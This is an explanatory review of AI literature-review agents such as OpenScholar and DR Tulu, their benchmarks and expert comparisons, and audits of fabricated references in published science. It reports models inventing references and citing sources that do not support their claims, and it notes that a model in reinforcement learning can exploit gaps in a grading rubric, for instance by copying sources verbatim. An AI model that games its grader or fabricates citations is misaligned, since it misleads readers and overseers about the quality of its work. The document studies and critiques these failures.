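PaperQA2 is a literature-review agent that uses GPT-4o to rerank, summarise and write. OpenScholar-8B scored 5.5 points higher at a hundredth of the cost or less. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to PaperQA2, which normally uses a collection of papers that its developers haven't released, so Asai and colleagues had to give it the open-access papers they found through their own retrieval and Semantic Scholar.

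More than half of GPT-4o's 12.7-point gain came from adding retrieved passages to the prompt. The rest depended on the reranker. Without it, the full pipeline scored 52.4, no better than plain retrieval.

"Correctness" is a misleading name for this score, because a system loses points if it gives no citations or excerpts, even if everything it writes is true. This accounts for some of GPT-4o's deficit when it works without retrieval. The rubrics also often give points for background that the question doesn't strictly need, which language models are good at supplying. The experts who wrote the rubrics could revise them after seeing answers from four AI services, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro.

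OpenScholar-8B's advantage is less consistent on the older datasets, which have simpler scoring. It beat GPT-4o by 76.4% to 65.8% on yes-or-no questions about biomedical papers, but GPT-4o without retrieval was slightly better at judging whether scientific claims are true, 77.8% to 76.0%.

### Comparison with experts

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answered the 108 questions in ScholarQA-Multi, using ordinary search engines if they wished but no language models. Sixteen experts, 12 of whom had also written answers, compared these answers with those from three systems. No expert judged answers to their own questions.

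| System | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

OpenScholar's main advantage was coverage. On a five-point scale, the 8B version scored 0.7 higher than the experts on coverage, but 0.3 lower on organization and 0.4 lower on relevance. The GPT-4o version scored higher than the experts on coverage and organization and matched them on relevance.

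The expert's short answer to the nanoparticle question described three cooling methods. OpenScholar with GPT-4o described at least four and gave the advantages and drawbacks of several. The judge preferred OpenScholar's answer for its detail, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques and left out some of the most representative work.

One objection is that people may simply prefer longer answers. The GPT-4o version's answers were 2.4 times as long as the experts', and the 8B version's were 2.0 times as long. In the published study, OpenScholar's answers were still longer, averaging 1,447 words for one version and 706 for the other, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

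To test this, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. The judges preferred the short version to the experts' answer or called it a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 76.8% for the full-length answers. So length alone doesn't explain the preference for the GPT-4o version. They didn't run this test on the 8B version, whose lead over the experts was much smaller.

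A more serious limitation is that the judges weren't asked to check the citations. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, and Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to the writing than to factual accuracy. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The study is good evidence that researchers find these answers useful as overviews, but it only weakly supports the claim that they are more accurate than an expert's.

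### Letting the model choose its searches

Ai2 developed OpenScholar into ScholarQA, and then into the report writer in Asta, its set of research agents. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe ScholarQA in *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution*. In October 2026, Ai2 released AstaBrief, an open 8B model for writing cited reports, according to its *Asta* page.

Deep Research Tulu (DR Tulu) departs further from the original design by choosing at each point whether to think, use a search tool or write its answer, whereas OpenScholar always follows the same sequence of steps. DR Tulu can search the web, open a web page or search for passages in papers, up to ten times per question. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) report that 90% of its searches on computer science literature questions were paper searches, but that it relied more on the web for general topics. Yih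 is one of the paper's 21 authors.

Shao and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and trained it on about 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A long research answer has no single correct version to check against, so another language model scores it with a rubric:

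score = Σ (weight × grade) / Σ (positive weights)

Each grade is 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer that gets 1 on a criterion with weight 2, 0.5 on one with weight 1, and 1 on a fault with weight −1 scores (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5.

A fixed rubric may miss facts that the model being trained finds later, and that model can learn to exploit the rubric's gaps. In DR Tulu's training, a language model writes the initial rubric from search results, then keeps adding criteria after comparing several of DR Tulu's answers. For example, if some answers copy their sources word for word to make the citations look accurate, a new criterion can penalise the copying. The system keeps the criteria that best separate good answers from bad ones and drops any that give every answer the same score.

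DR Tulu scored 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, the successor to OpenScholar's computer science benchmark, compared with 79.6 for OpenAI's Deep Research. Across four benchmarks it averaged 65.6, close to 64.9 for Deep Research and 65.8 for GPT-5 with search. It cost about $0.002 per question, while Deep Research cost $1.80.

These results support flexible searching less than they appear to. Ai2's ScholarQA, which follows a fixed sequence and uses Claude Sonnet, scored 87.7 on ScholarQA-CS2, almost the same as DR Tulu. DR Tulu is cheaper and averages much higher on the other topics. The changing rubrics also contributed little, since keeping only the initial ones lowered the average by at most two points. The ScholarQA-CS2 score may also be easy to raise. In one experiment, training with a single general rubric increased it from 73.4 to 80.6 but lowered the scores on the other three benchmarks.

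### AstaBench

ScholarQA-CS2 is one of 11 benchmarks in AstaBench, which Yih did not co-author. The benchmarks contain more than 2,400 problems covering literature, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. AstaBench also includes DS-1000, the data-science problems used in CodeRAG-Bench.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) provides standard search tools that return only papers from before a set date, to separate an agent's ability from its access to information. OpenScholar's comparison with PaperQA2 also had trouble separating the two. Agents can still use their own tools, but the leaderboard marks those that do, and it lists costs next to scores.

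Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents, using models from 2025 and earlier. The top three systems on ScholarQA-CS2 scored about 85% or higher, mainly because of their citations. Most other specialised products did no better than a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools.

Results were much worse beyond the literature tasks. Ai2's own Asta v0 had the best overall score, 53.0%, and no agent scored above 34% on data analysis. On complete research projects, the best agents completed about 70% of the individual steps but completed every step in at most 5% of projects.

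## Fabricated references and citations that do not support their claims

A program can catch most fabricated references by looking up their titles, but someone has to read the cited passage to find out whether it supports the claim. OpenScholar reports that OpenScholar-8B cited no nonexistent papers in tests. But the model's citation F1, which measures how well citations support claims, was only between 43 and 57 on questions that require several papers.

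### How often models invent papers

Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer literature questions without search and list the titles of the papers they cited. They then checked whether each title existed. These are the averages per answer, with OpenScholar-8B for comparison:

| Model | Fabricated references, computer science | Fabricated references, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.52 of 5.74 (78.7%) | 4.97 of 5.24 (94.8%) |
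| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.78 of 6.14 (78.1%) | 6.74 of 6.98 (96.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.79 of 5.20 (92.1%) | 5.46 of 5.58 (97.6%) |
| OpenScholar-8B | 0 of 9.65 | 0 of 6.25 |

GPT-4o therefore cited about one real paper per answer in computer science, and about one in every four answers in biomedicine.

According to the preprint's abstract, GPT-4o fabricates citations 78–90% of the time, and the University of Washington repeated this figure when the paper appeared in *Nature*. This range doesn't match the preprint's table, where the biomedical figure is 94.8%. The results section gives 78–98%, which is the correct range for the three models together.

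OpenScholar fabricated no references mostly because each of its citations is a number that points to a retrieved passage. The model could still name another paper in its prose or print a number that matches no passage, but it has little opportunity to invent a reference. It can still attach a real passage's number to a claim that the passage doesn't support.

### Newer models without search

Models have improved since GPT-4o, but they still invent references when they work from parametric knowledge alone. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. It then searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave and checked near-matches by hand.

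The models fabricated the reference in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of its references. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%.

Many of the other references named a real paper but got its details wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, but listed the authors correctly in only 28.7% of those. Models typically named the right first author and made up the co-authors. A reader can still find such a paper, so this error is less serious than inventing one. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

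GPT-4o did much better here than in OpenScholar's biomedical test, giving a real paper with a working identifier 47.1% of the time. This test asked for a single reference to fit a given passage, while OpenScholar's asked for a whole answer with its own reference list. A fabrication rate therefore describes a model on a particular task. Both tests also asked for references explicitly. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't established whether models produce citations without being asked.

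### What search does to fabrication

A model with access to search may still fabricate references, because it can write some from memory. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on four cardiology topics with web search available. Experts rated 90% of the articles it found as relevant, a higher share than for any of the other four tools. But it fabricated some references when asked for longer lists on emerging topics.

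Models can also invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in reports by ten systems. It counted an address as fabricated if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. Some real pages never enter the archive, so a few of these addresses may once have worked.

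By this measure, 3.0% of the addresses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search were fabricated, compared with 13.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. The two deep-research agents, which search many times before writing a long report, had a combined rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the simpler search systems. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Gemini's, because Gemini supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, which would resemble OpenScholar's approach, but they couldn't inspect either agent.

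Checking links before answering also reduces the share that are broken. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for testing links, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

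### Fabricated references in published papers

Authors, reviewers and editors could remove fabricated references before publication, but many get through. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

They first searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of papers and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly. This left 1.54% unmatched, and they found some of those on Google Scholar.

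A reference that no search finds may still be real, since no database is complete. But the share of references not found was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the increase as fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of references were not found before and 1.4% are not found now, the estimated fabrication rate is 0.4%. By August 2025 the estimates were 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 1.91% for SSRN and 0.27% for PubMed Central.

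These rates amount to about 12,700 fabricated references a month. Assuming the trends continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for 2025. They consider this a lower bound because they check only titles and tolerate misspellings. The estimate depends on the projection and on the assumption that nothing else made references harder to match. Because the method estimates only a total, it can't establish that any particular reference is fabricated.

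Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many real ones, which makes the problem hard to spot. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Computer science conferences have had the same problem. According to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), an investigation of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, found at least one AI hallucination in 60 of them.

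In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of fabricated references in *The Lancet*. They scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers had not been corrected. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

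Both audits found that fabrication rose sharply from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The *Lancet* audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper may well lack one. According to Practical Neurology, it also estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The *Lancet* count is therefore better evidence about particular papers than about the total.

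Neither audit proves that language models caused the increase. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI, which supports the link to language models.

### Do OpenScholar's citations support its claims?

The audits check only whether a reference exists. For OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues also measured support, using citation F1. These are the scores on the four datasets that require several papers:

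| System | Computer science | Mixed fields | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar with Llama 70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

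GPT-4o alone scores almost nothing because most of its references are fabricated and most of the real ones don't support its claims. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4o because the scorer was given only the abstracts of these real papers and would have missed any support in the main text. But this can't account for much of the gap, since most of the cited papers don't exist.

OpenScholar beat every system it was tested against on correctness but not on citations, although the University of Washington announced that it outperformed them all. On citations, OpenScholar-8B and PaperQA2 score almost the same in computer science, PaperQA2 leads in biomedicine and mixed fields, and OpenScholar-8B is slightly ahead in neuroscience. PaperQA2 also writes much shorter answers, which cover less of the literature but contain fewer claims that need support.

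OpenScholar with GPT-4o was the version experts liked best, but they weren't asked to check the citations. It cites less accurately than the 8B version on three of the four datasets. It does cite more accurately on all three older datasets, where one paper is enough to answer each question. The 8B model was trained on cited answers that draw on several papers, which may have helped it with the harder questions.

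### What "on par with human experts" rests on

The claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as human experts comes from an automatic comparison in the preprint's appendix. Asai and colleagues ran their citation scorer on the experts' answers to the 108 mixed-field questions and on the systems' answers to the same questions:

| Author of the answers | Average words | Papers cited | Citation precision | Citation recall |
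|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 |

The experts' scores give an F1 of 42.9, almost identical to OpenScholar-8B's 42.8, so on this measure the claim holds for the 8B version but not for the GPT-4o version. PaperQA2 did better than the experts.

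The experts' low scores also raise doubts about the scorer, a language model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim. The experts had found the papers themselves and were instructed to copy out the supporting paragraph for every citation, yet the scorer found adequate support for only 41.5% of their claims. Some of the experts may have been careless, but more likely the scorer missed much of the support.

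This fits Asai and colleagues' concern that scoring each sentence separately is too strict. The expert and the model could also get equal scores for different faults. An expert might lose points for citing a paper once for three sentences, while the model loses them for citing the wrong passage. Finding out would require checking the citations by hand, which Asai and colleagues leave to future work.

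Strict scoring probably doesn't explain all of the GPT-4o version's deficit. That version cites fewer papers in a longer answer, so it may leave more sentences uncited, which would lower its recall. But its precision is also lower, and uncited sentences don't count towards precision.

The scorer for the newer ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark seems to make the opposite error. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human experts on the same claims. The scorer agreed with the experts 69% of the time on citation recall and 75% on precision, and was usually more lenient than they were. It also gives half credit when a system supplies only a paper's title, without an excerpt. The high citation scores on the newer benchmark therefore don't show how much citations have improved since OpenScholar.

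### Support in newer research tools

Current tools with web search usually link to a real page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the facts. Some of the results, as percentages:

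| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

The scoring may make support look rarer than it is. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This avoids penalising a writer who cites once for several sentences, but it penalises citations for not supporting sentences the writer never meant them to cover. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about, and the team reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions to calibrate it.

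As the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. OpenScholar reports a similar decline on a much smaller scale, with Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, citing less accurately as the number of passages grew.

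*ReportBench* (2025), an earlier test, found higher rates. In OpenAI Deep Research's reports, 78.9% of the cited statements matched their sources, compared with 72.9% for Gemini Deep Research. The test used different tasks and a looser standard, counting a statement as a match if it was consistent in meaning with its source, so the gap between the studies doesn't show that newer tools are worse.

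*ReportBench* also used language models with web access to check statements without citations, and judged 95.8% of OpenAI's and 92.2% of Gemini's to be correct. A claim can be true even if its citation is missing or wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched experts on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, although a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. The bad references accompanied both right and wrong answers, so readers could not use them to tell which answers to trust.
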